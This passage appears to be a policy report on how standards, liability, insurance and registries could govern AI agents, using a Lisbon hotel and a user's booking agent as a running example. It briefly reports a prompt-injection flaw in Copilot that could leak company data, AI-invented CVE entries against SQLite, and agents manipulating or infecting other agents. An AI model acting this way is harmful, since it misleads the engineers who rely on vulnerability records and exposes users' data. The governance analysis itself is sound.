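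The rules come from the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers vote, but in practice the browser makers make the final decision. In 2019 the authorities voted down a proposal to limit certificates to a lifetime of about 13 months. A few months later Apple announced that its browser would reject certificates with longer lifetimes, and the authorities complied. In 2025 the Forum agreed, with no votes against, to cut the maximum lifetime to 47 days by 2029.

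Browser makers also need to know when an authority has made a mistake. Since 2018 Chrome has required authorities to enter new certificates in public logs. Each log condenses all its entries into one short value that lets outsiders detect whether the operator later deletes or alters an entry. The logs can't prevent false certificates, but they make them hard to hide, because website owners can watch the logs for certificates they never requested. In 2015 Google found through the logs that Symantec had issued an unauthorised certificate for google.com.

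This is the quickest of the five routes and the least accountable. Four unelected companies decide, and one of them, Google, also runs a certificate authority. The arrangement is tolerable partly because a website can easily get another certificate. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, has issued them automatically and for free since 2015.

### Legal mandate: signed telephone calls

American law requires telephone companies to use a technical standard that private bodies wrote. The IETF designed STIR, a way to sign a caller's number, and two telecoms industry groups, ATIS and the SIP Forum, adapted it for telephone networks as SHAKEN. Congress passed the TRACED Act in 2019 to reduce fraudulent robocalls. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) then required large companies to sign calls by June 2021 and gave most small ones until 2022 or 2023.

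The caller's telephone company signs a short record containing both numbers, the time and a grade. An A means the company knows who the customer is and that the customer has the right to use the number. A B means it knows only who the customer is, and a C usually means the call came from another network. An industry board sets the policy, and a private administrator, iconectiv, decides which telephone companies may obtain certificates.

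The results are disappointing. The signature survives only on internet-based links, so one piece of old equipment along the way can remove it. According to TransNexus, a telecoms software company, only about two in five calls still had a signature on arrival in 2024. YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app, estimated that Americans received 50.5 billion robocalls in 2021 and 52.8 billion in 2024. Those totals include legal calls such as pharmacy reminders. Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission about unwanted calls fell by more than half over the same period. The standard may have helped a little, but enforcement and call-blocking apps could equally explain the fall.

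A signature is also reliable only if the company that signs a call properly checks the caller's right to the number. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls with an AI imitation of President Biden's voice. Lingo Telecom had given the calls an A rating without properly checking the customer's right to the number, and later paid $1 million to settle with the FCC. The FCC can also impose a stronger penalty by removing a company from its robocall database, which requires other telephone companies to refuse its calls. It removed over 1,200 companies in August 2025.

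A law on agent credentials could fail in the same two ways. Elena's permission might disappear at a gateway between the hotel and the taxi firm, or a careless company might vouch for an agent it had never checked.

### Legal presumption: Europe's harmonised standards

EU product laws usually set general goals and leave the details to standards. The European Commission asks CEN, CENELEC or ETSI to write a standard. If the Commission then lists it in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a company that follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. A company may use another method, but it has to prove that the method meets those requirements.

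The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers most software and connected devices, shows how strong this incentive can be. Its main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Makers of certain important products, including identity management systems and virtual assistants for smart homes, can generally assess their own products only if they follow a harmonised standard or hold an accepted certificate. Otherwise they have to pay an outside assessor, so a late standard costs them money. The Commission has scheduled the last of 41 standards for October 2027, six weeks before the deadline.

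The AI Act has already run into this problem. In 2023 the Commission asked for standards by April 2025, but the committee missed the date, and its draft on quality management didn't reach public enquiry until that October. The Commission responded in November 2025 by proposing to delay the law. The start date for rules on high-risk uses such as hiring would move from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest, and the date for rules on AI inside regulated products would move from August 2027 to August 2028 at the latest.

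An earlier case suggests that the system can work once the standards exist. The EU postponed its security rules for wireless devices by a year, to August 2025, because the standards were not ready. The Commission then listed the standards with restrictions, which corrected a weak point without rewriting the whole text. For example, a device that let its owner skip setting a password would not get the presumption of conformity. The EU's highest court also ruled in 2024 that the public should have access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law, which weakens the complaint that engineers must pay to read the rules.

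### Who could refuse Elena's agent

| Route | Who could refuse an agent without a valid credential | What a small developer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | Government agencies | A laboratory test, perhaps at FIPS 140 prices |
| Contract | Card networks, banks and payment companies | An agreement with a payment company |
| Gatekeeper | Large shopping sites, app stores and companies that filter web traffic | A signing key and the gatekeeper's approval |
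| Legal mandate | Any business that the law orders to check | A certificate from an approved issuer |
| Legal presumption | Market regulators, which can take a product off sale | Compliance with the standard, or separate proof |

Payment contracts are probably the best way to make a standard binding on agents that spend money. The hotel and Elena already have agreements with companies in the card system, and her bank could decline a booking that lacked a signed mandate. Payment contracts would do nothing about agents that only read websites or break into computers.

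Gatekeepers could cover those readers sooner, for example by admitting only visitors that sign their requests through Web Bot Auth. But a large website may have its own reasons for refusing an agent. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, and accused it of disguising its shopping agent as an ordinary browser. Amazon has a legitimate interest in knowing who visits its site, but it also runs a competing shopping assistant. Published admission rules and a right of appeal to an outside body would help show which motive is behind a refusal.

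The price of a credential matters most to small developers. A $200,000 test costs two cents per user for a company with ten million users and $200 per user for one with a thousand. Let's Encrypt shows that a credential can be free if it proves only control of a name and a machine can issue it. Free, automatic credentials should therefore be available before any rule lets websites turn away agents without a credential.

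A standard can also exclude people who run open-weight models, which anyone can download. Suppose Elena runs one on her own laptop. She can get a credential from her bank if it identifies her as the agent's operator, whoever made the model. But she can't meet a rule that requires the model's maker to vouch for the agent, because the maker doesn't know she exists. A rule that accepted only tested models would also exclude her as soon as she adjusted the model, much as a patch invalidates a FIPS 140 certificate. Rules about identity and payment should therefore apply to operators. Criminals can still run open-weight models without a credential, so the hotel has to defend itself against agents that don't present one.

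### What Congress has proposed

Three proposals were before the US Congress in early December 2026, and none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a common structure in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would organise evaluations of advanced models and the government could block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Binding rules |
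|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent verifiers | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verifiers | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy; discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, and liability for unintended actions against third parties |

Hashim and colleagues describe all three bills as regulating models and the companies that develop them. None would specify a protocol, set a deadline for a hotel to stop accepting a cancelled token, or require an agent to have a credential, so the hotel would still not know whose agent was calling.

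They would affect agents indirectly. The regulator could keep an unsafe model from running Elena's assistant, and the SAFE AI Act might give the hotel a claim if a developer's model broke into its reservation system. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also lists incident reporting and civil penalties, which NIST's October practices lack. Hashim and colleagues consider the proposal the strongest of the three but object that most of it would start only after 18 months. The White House has moved faster and given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

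Small developers would probably escape most of these duties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the original FRONTIER Act, from July, varied its requirements by developer size and focused on a "handful of companies". Someone who builds a booking agent on another company's model isn't the main target. A licence like MONITOR's could place a greater burden on frontier models with open weights, because nobody can recall copies after release.

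The bills may also leave agent makers with different rules in different states. The July bill aimed to avoid a patchwork of state laws, but none of the current proposals would override stronger state laws. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". This leaves states free to go further, and it makes a common technical standard more useful because several states could cite it.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a private testing industry would have to start from scratch, and that with only about five leading companies, government testing could be faster and more independent. But any approval system can move only as fast as the agency's staff, as the FIPS 140 queue showed for years. A government agency could feasibly test five companies' models, but not every booking agent.

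### Liability and insurance

The card networks have also spread a standard by changing who pays for fraud. American shops did not have to buy chip readers, but from October 2015 the loss from a counterfeit card used in a shop generally fell on whichever side, the shop or the card's issuer, had not adopted chip technology. Visa reported that by March 2019 counterfeit fraud had fallen by 87% at merchants that had upgraded. Some thieves switched to online fraud, which the chip did not prevent.

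A similar rule could work for agents. If the hotel charged Elena $400 without checking a mandate that allowed only $310, the hotel would bear the loss. If the agent's platform had altered the mandate, the platform would pay. The rule wouldn't settle a dispute about a poor room within her limit, and it would protect only people with some connection to the payment.

Third parties harmed by AI agents need a right to sue. Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for them to sue the agents' developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. There have been new calls for liability rules after this year's incidents, some of which happened during testing, before any product was on sale (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products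 sold from 9 December 2026, cover software, and a court will presume a product defective if it broke a relevant safety law. But they compensate people rather than companies, so the hotel couldn't use them to recover the cost of a break-in.

Lawmakers also have to decide how much protection from liability a company earns by following a standard. Full immunity would encourage companies to do the minimum, and would let the people who write the standard decide which victims go without compensation. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that liability "with no blanket safe harbor" would create consequences for breaching a company's other duties. Courts could reasonably treat compliance as evidence of care and still ask whether the company ignored a danger it knew about.

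Insurers can enforce a standard by refusing to cover anyone who doesn't meet it. American insurers helped fund Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s because faulty electrical equipment was burning down the buildings they insured. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, is trying something similar with AIUC-1, an agent standard that it links to audits and insurance.

Agents are harder to insure than wiring. Insurers have few past claims on which to base prices, and one fault in a popular model could cause losses for thousands of customers on the same day. In 2025 several large American insurers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. If hotels began to demand insurance before insurers became more willing to cover AI, a small developer might be unable to buy it at any price, even if it had followed the standard carefully.

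## Clearinghouses and registries: what they would do and who should run them

Insurers could price coverage for agents more easily if somebody collected reports of the losses agents cause. Hotels would need such reports too if, for example, an agent made four hundred false reservations in Lisbon one night. They would want to know who is responsible for the agent, whether anyone has cancelled its credential, what it did elsewhere and how to recover their money. Answering each of these four questions is a separate job, though proposals for "a registry" or "a clearinghouse" often combine them.

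| Job | Records | Who may write | Who may read | If an entry is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming and registering agents | An identifier, a key or address, and the responsible operator | The operator, through the registry | Anyone, except for private details | Messages or blame go to the wrong party |
| Publishing cancelled credentials | Whether each credential is valid, suspended or revoked | The issuer | Any service that accepts the credential | A thief carries on, or an honest agent has to stop |
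| Collecting reports | The flaw or incident, the product and the evidence | Researchers, makers, victims and perhaps agents | The public, or a closed group for sensitive reports | Engineers "fix" sound software or miss a real fault |
| Settling payments and disputes | Debts, payments and proof of consent | The parties and their payment companies | The same parties, plus supervisors | The wrong person pays |

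There are good reasons to keep these jobs apart. A register of names should be public and change slowly, whereas incident reports often contain secrets. A list of cancelled credentials has to be current to the minute, and a body that guarantees payments needs its own money to cover defaults.

### Names: IANA and ICANN

The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) keeps the internet's most important names and numbers unique. It maintains the root zone, which lists top-level domains such as .com and .pt and the servers responsible for each. It also allocates blocks of IP addresses to five regional registries and records the codes that IETF protocols use. The organisation that runs .pt, not IANA, keeps the record for the Lisbon hotel's domain, because each operator maintains only its own level.

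Anyone can look up a domain, but only its holder can change where it leads. If a fraudster registers a .com name that looks like a hotel chain's, the chain can complain to an arbitration panel. The panel can transfer the name to the chain if the fraudster registered and used it in bad faith, and the fraudster then has ten business days to go to court. The World Intellectual Property Organization charges $1,500 for a one-person panel. The process doesn't refund guests who paid the fraudster.

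Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, kept the lists under US government contracts until a new Californian non-profit, ICANN, took over the job in 1998. The Commerce Department still checked every change to the root zone before the company Verisign published it. Other governments disliked this, and in March 2014 the department offered to give up its role if the internet community produced a plan that didn't put governments in charge. Some American politicians feared that authoritarian countries would gain influence over the internet. Four US states sued, but a judge refused to block the change. The contract ended on 1 October 2016, and ordinary users noticed no difference.

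ICANN's customers now have ways to discipline it. The IETF and the regional registries have their own agreements with ICANN and can, at least in principle, move their records to another operator. Community groups can reject ICANN's budget or remove its board. ICANN also keeps its job narrow. When Ukraine asked it to revoke .ru in February 2022, ICANN refused to take sides. If it had agreed, other governments would have had reason to fear for their own domains.

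Business agents can already use this system because A2A and the Universal Commerce Protocol find them by domain. Elena's personal agent has no domain, so it would need another kind of entry.

### Cancelled credentials

Card networks used to send shops printed booklets of stolen card numbers, which were out of date by the time cashiers used them. Web certificates had a faster method, in which the browser checked each certificate with the authority that issued it. Let's Encrypt, one such authority, closed its checking service in August 2025, mainly because each query could reveal which website someone was visiting. The service was answering about 340 billion queries a month when Let's Encrypt decided to close it. Firefox now downloads a compressed list of cancelled certificates instead, at about 300 kilobytes a day.

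W3C has standardised a similar list for digital credentials. Each credential has one bit in a long row, which is 0 if the credential is valid and 1 if it is cancelled. The row has at least 131,072 bits (16 kilobytes). The hotel downloads the whole row, so the issuer can't tell which guest's agent the hotel is checking. An issuer can keep one row for permanent revocations and another for suspensions, which it can undo.

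When a theft is suspected at two in the morning, suspending the credential is better than revoking it. If the suspicion is wrong, Elena confirms that all is well and her agent resumes, whereas a mistaken revocation would force her to get a new credential. A clearinghouse could combine the lists from thousands of issuers into one feed, so that a small hotel needs only one connection. It should pass on each list with the issuer's signature intact, so that the feed's operator cannot forge a cancellation, though it could still delay one.

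### Flaws: the CVE list and the National Vulnerability Database

The closest model for reporting flaws is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which the non-profit MITRE has run since 1999 with US government money. A researcher reports a flaw to one of several hundred numbering authorities, mostly software makers. The authority gives the flaw a number and writes a short public record. NIST's National Vulnerability Database copies new records within about an hour, and its analysts then add severity scores and affected versions (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). Companies' security tools use these details to rank flaws for repair.

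The CVE system nearly stopped in April 2025, when MITRE's contract was about to run out. KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding expires for key cyber vulnerability database* (2025) reported that nobody would add new entries after 16 April. CISA, which funds the list, extended the contract at the last moment. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* put the contract at $57.8 million and the extension at 11 months. Matt Hartman of CISA later denied that money had been the problem and blamed "a contract administration issue". That explanation is still worrying, because it means an administrative problem at one agency could have halted a list used worldwide.

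During the scare, a group of board members launched a non-profit CVE Foundation to secure the programme's independence, according to Government Technology. CISA and MITRE have since renegotiated the contract to remove the looming expiry date. CSO's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) cites sources who say the programme now appears to have a protected line in CISA's budget. Some members of Congress want to go further and write CISA's role in the programme into the 2027 defence bill, according to *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026). *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that, by August, officials were warning that rigid rules could stop the programme from adapting.

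Funding the CVE list doesn't ensure that NIST's vulnerability database has enough analysts. CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026), and were nearly a third higher in the first quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter of 2025. NIST's staff added details to almost 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. Since 15 April 2026 they have given priority to the most serious kinds of flaws, such as those in critical software and those that attackers already exploit. NIST moved the backlog from before March 2026 to a "Not Scheduled" category. It has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organization that assigned the CVE number supplies one. Anyone who thinks a neglected flaw is dangerous can email NIST to request an analysis.

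Harold Booth, who also co-wrote NIST's papers on agent identity, told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). AI is adding to the workload. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI has measurably changed how fast people find and exploit flaws, and which types they find. In August NIST asked the public 30 questions about rebuilding the database with more automation.

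CISA published a plan for better CVE data in September and has since introduced a new framework for the programme. *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) examined the framework's effects on businesses in November. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reported that experts doubted the September plan because it didn't deal with software identifiers or publish baseline figures. If a hotel's tools can't match the product named in a record to the software the hotel runs, the warning is useless. Identifiers will matter even more for agents. Kraishan found that many MCP servers change their descriptions or hosts under the same name, so a record would have to state exactly which version had the flaw.

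### Incidents: sharing centres and confidential reports

CVE entries describe a fault in a particular product. They can cover some agent problems. Microsoft's Copilot assistant, for example, received an entry in 2025 for a prompt-injection flaw that could leak company data. But the four hundred false reservations may not involve a faulty product, because the agent's owner may have told it to make them.

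Information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) handle reports of that kind. President Clinton called for them in 1998, and banks founded one of the first a year later. Members pay dues and send in details of attacks. The staff can remove the victim's name and pass on a warning with a colour label. Recipients may not share a red warning, but they may share a green one with their wider community. A hotel chain can already join an ISAC for retail and hospitality, though the small hotel in Lisbon may not have the money or staff to do so. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an ISAC devoted to AI.

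Secrecy encourages victims to report, but it makes errors harder to correct. If a member wrongly accuses an agent, the agent's maker may see bookings fall without ever learning why. Unless a police investigation requires silence, a sharing centre for agents should therefore tell the operator what the accusation is, without naming the accuser.

Chan and colleagues propose that agents report the incidents they observe. When one agent's output infects another company's agent, the company running the first can't observe the damage, but the second agent might. Reports from affected agents would also cover incidents caused by agents that people run on their own computers, which no provider monitors. Existing AI incident databases accept reports only from people, and Chan and colleagues point out that no government or company has committed to act on those reports.

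Companies will hesitate to report incidents that embarrass them. Aviation has dealt with this since 1976 by having pilots report mistakes to NASA instead of the regulator. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons, and the regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. NIST's October practices on incidents encourage reporting but offer no such protection.

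### Payments and disputes

Financial clearinghouses reduce the number and size of payments by adding up what everyone owes. Suppose a travel site owes a hotel €100 for a room, the hotel owes a taxi firm €80 for its guests' rides, and the taxi firm owes the travel site €70 for advertising.

| Company | Owes | Is owed | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel site | €100 | €70 | Pays €30 |
| B, hotel | €80 | €100 | Receives €20 |
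| C, taxi firm | €70 | €80 | Receives €10 |

A pays €30 to the clearinghouse, which sends €20 to B and €10 to C. Payments of €30 have settled €250 of debts. If A goes bankrupt before paying, the shortfall is €30, whereas without the clearinghouse the hotel alone might have lost €100. Someone still has to cover the €30, so clearinghouses that guarantee payment collect deposits from their members in advance.

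Suppose the €100 room turns out to be one of the false reservations. If the clearinghouse reopened the day's accounts, B would owe €80 instead of receiving €20, and it might already have spent the money. Clearing systems therefore usually treat a settled payment as final and correct mistakes with a new payment. Here, B pays A €100, which leaves every company with the correct balance.

Netting might suit agents that make many small purchases. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, since updated with data to 1 September 2026) examined 432,913 x402 payments on Base, a blockchain. The median payment was about an eighth of a cent. An agent that made a thousand purchases of that size could settle them with one payment of about $1.20. But there isn't much to clear yet. The payments came to $130,171, most of it from one day when the same money passed repeatedly between accounts, and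 the number of payments fell from 240,098 in March to 1,098 in August. These figures cover only one implementation on one blockchain, so total x402 use is probably higher.

A person or a panel needs to weigh the evidence in a dispute. Chan and colleagues suggest that two users could agree in advance to reverse a deal if an independent third party finds that one agent manipulated the other. They also warn that easy reversals could make users and developers careless, and that merchants would struggle to plan if they didn't know which orders would stand. A small charge for each reversal might reduce both problems. Card companies already refund disputed purchases, so they could run this service sooner than a new institution.

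### Proposals for agents

Chan and colleagues describe an agent ID that identifies one running copy of an agent and can carry certificates about it, such as one listing the tools it may use. If that copy splits a harmful task among several helpers, the ID could link their actions. They are cautious about certifying that an agent will behave well, because nobody can yet guarantee it. They cite a study of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, which found certified sites less trustworthy than uncertified ones, since dishonest sites had the most to gain from buying a seal.

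Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) present a more detailed design from a workshop of 25 specialists in August. An agent's principal would register it with a third-party registry. The agent would then show each business a different identifier, which only the registry could trace to the principal. The registry would also hold a profile of the agent, listing its maker and underlying model, the principal's identity and the limits of the agent's authority. A neutral third party could keep the sensitive parts in escrow and release them only through a legal process after the agent caused harm.

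The hotel would choose how much to check. For a single room at €175, it might confirm only that the agent is registered. For a group booking worth €5,000, it could ask the registry whether the agent may spend that much. After the false reservations, the hotels could ask a court to order the release of the owner's name. Hadfield and colleagues say the design needs no new law or government body because existing standards support most of its parts.

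Agents can copy themselves, and Hadfield and colleagues want the system to track the copies. They also want it to work for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. A central registry would struggle to do this alone. If 100 million agents each made ten copies a day, it would have to record over 11,000 registrations a second. It would be simpler to register each agent once and let its operator sign short-lived credentials for the copies, much as companies already do for their own programs.

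Some agent registries already run on blockchains. ERC-8004, a standard for Ethereum and compatible blockchains, defines separate registries for agents' identities, their reputations and checks of their work. Anyone can register an agent or leave feedback for a small fee, and no single company can delete an entry. Shen and colleagues counted 530,266 registrations across 16 blockchains by September 2026. By comparison, the search of 36 million domains described earlier found only 310 valid A2A cards.

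The two counts measure different things, and much of the ERC-8004 total looks artificial. On some blockchains, nearly every account had registered exactly one agent, which suggests that people opened accounts in bulk hoping to receive free tokens. On Avalanche, 54 accounts had registered an average of more than thirty agents each. The reputation entries are even less reliable. Only 21,872 accounts wrote all 505,567 of them, and a single account wrote every entry on the Gnosis blockchain. Shen and colleagues conclude that these registries "certify that a record exists rather than that it means anything". Owners can also sell registrations, so a fraudster could buy an agent's registration and acquire its good reputation.

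### Public, private or mixed

CVE's near loss of funding is a strong argument against relying on one government for money. Funding by private membership can fail too, because the people who most need a warning may not be able to afford it. The ISAC for American state and local governments had to start charging when its federal funding ended in September 2025. ICANN is funded mainly by small fees on domain names, which give it a steady income from the people who benefit. A similar fee of 20 cents a year on 50 million agents would raise $10 million a year. But a registry that depends on fees has less reason to expel a bad customer.

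Governments also have an interest in what a registry contains, so a foreign hotel may not want the FBI or China's internet regulator to hold the list of who owns which agent. A private operator has conflicts of interest too, especially if it sells agents. If Google ran the only registry, it could delay a rival's registrations. ICANN's arrangement is a reasonable compromise for domain names because no government or single company controls the list.

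Liability is harder to arrange. American law limits when people can sue a federal agency, and private operators usually limit their liability by contract. Unlimited liability would also be dangerous. In 2021 AFRINIC, Africa's regional address registry, tried to take back more than six million addresses from one company. The company sued, and a court in Mauritius froze the registry's bank accounts. AFRINIC later went about three years without a working board. A registry for agents should be liable for its own carelessness, such as ignoring a cancellation for six hours, but not for everything a registered agent does. People who report honestly also need protection from liability. American companies that share signs of cyberattacks have had this protection since 2015, though the law lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025.

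Systems that mix public and private bodies can work well. The US network for payroll and bill payments has two operators, the Federal Reserve and a company owned by banks, and a non-profit writes the rules for both. For agents, several competing registries could follow common rules set by a non-profit like ICANN. Issuers should publish lists of the credentials they have cancelled, and public or private bodies should distribute copies. Payment companies can settle debts and disputes under financial supervisors, as they already do for cards. The case for public funding is strongest for flaw and incident reporting, because everyone benefits from warnings but few want to pay for them. Several governments should share the cost, and the confidential reports should go to an operator without the power to punish.

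### Outages, surveillance, exclusion and false reports

When a central service fails, it can stop everyone who relies on it at once. In November 2020, one of Apple's servers for checking software certificates slowed down, and apps on many Macs took minutes to open. The domain name system is sturdier because computers around the world keep copies of its records, for up to two days for the root zone. Registries and lists of cancelled credentials could work the same way. During an outage, a taxi firm might accept yesterday's list for a €20 ride, while a hotel could hold a €5,000 booking until the service returned. A clearinghouse that guarantees payments is harder to copy because the copies would share the same debts. Hong Kong's futures exchange closed for four days in October 1987 when the company that guaranteed its trades couldn't cover the losses. This risk is another reason to use existing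 payment companies, which supervisors already watch.

The proposed registry could also reveal where someone travels, shops and sees a doctor, because it can link an agent's different identifiers and would receive each query about them. Most of these queries would be unnecessary if the agent carried signed answers. The registry should keep the identifiers and the escrow holder should keep the names, so that a thief or a curious official would need both sets of records to identify someone. Neither measure removes the risk, since a court could order both organizations to open their files. Chan and colleagues note that even the threat of exposure can deter whistleblowers, which is a good reason not to require identification for reading public pages.

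Registration is optional in Hadfield and colleagues' design, but it could become compulsory in practice if the large hotel chains and shopping sites all demanded it. A student who runs an open model on a laptop would then have to register or lose access to them. Hadfield and colleagues also worry that strict limits on agents' access to payments could push agents towards cryptocurrencies, which have less oversight. Free registration would let the student join, but ERC-8004 shows the problem with entries that cost almost nothing. Shen and colleagues suggest requiring deposits or proof that a real person is behind each entry. A deposit is a poor choice, since a fraudster can treat it as a business expense while the student may not have the money. It would be fairer to accept proof of something most people already have, such as a bank account, and to offer another route for those who don't.

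False reports are already a serious problem for CVE. In late July 2026, dozens of invented flaws appeared in the list, many of them in SQLite, a database program built into most phones and browsers. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, reports that AI had made up 54 of the 55 entries from one source. In *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, the security company JFrog describes checking some of them and finding that the code they cited was missing or unrelated to the supposed flaw, and that the sample attacks didn't work. The National Vulnerability Database had nevertheless rated them critical, and the software company Red Hat at first gave one the maximum score of ten.

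SQLite's creator, Richard Hipp, complained that MITRE demanded proof to remove an entry but not to add one. He also confirmed in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (Hipp, 2026) that MITRE had never contacted the developers. MITRE withdrew the whole batch on the day JFrog published its analysis, according to *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (Coopersmith, 2026). Some projects protect themselves by becoming their own numbering authority, but Hipp looked at the procedure and decided that he already had "enough process" in his life. The arrangement also has a weakness, because a maker that controls the entries can refuse to record a real flaw.

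Even with a good filter, most of the reports a clearinghouse keeps could be false. Suppose it receives 10,000 reports a day, of which 200 are true, about the same share as in the batch that Constantin describes. A filter that passes 95% of true reports and only 5% of false ones would let through 190 true reports and 490 false ones. The clearinghouse should therefore know who filed each report, mark it as unconfirmed and contact the maker before scoring it. If attackers were already using the flaw, it could score the report without waiting for the maker to reply. An unconfirmed entry shouldn't lead an AI coding agent to change working software or a hotel to turn Elena's agent away.
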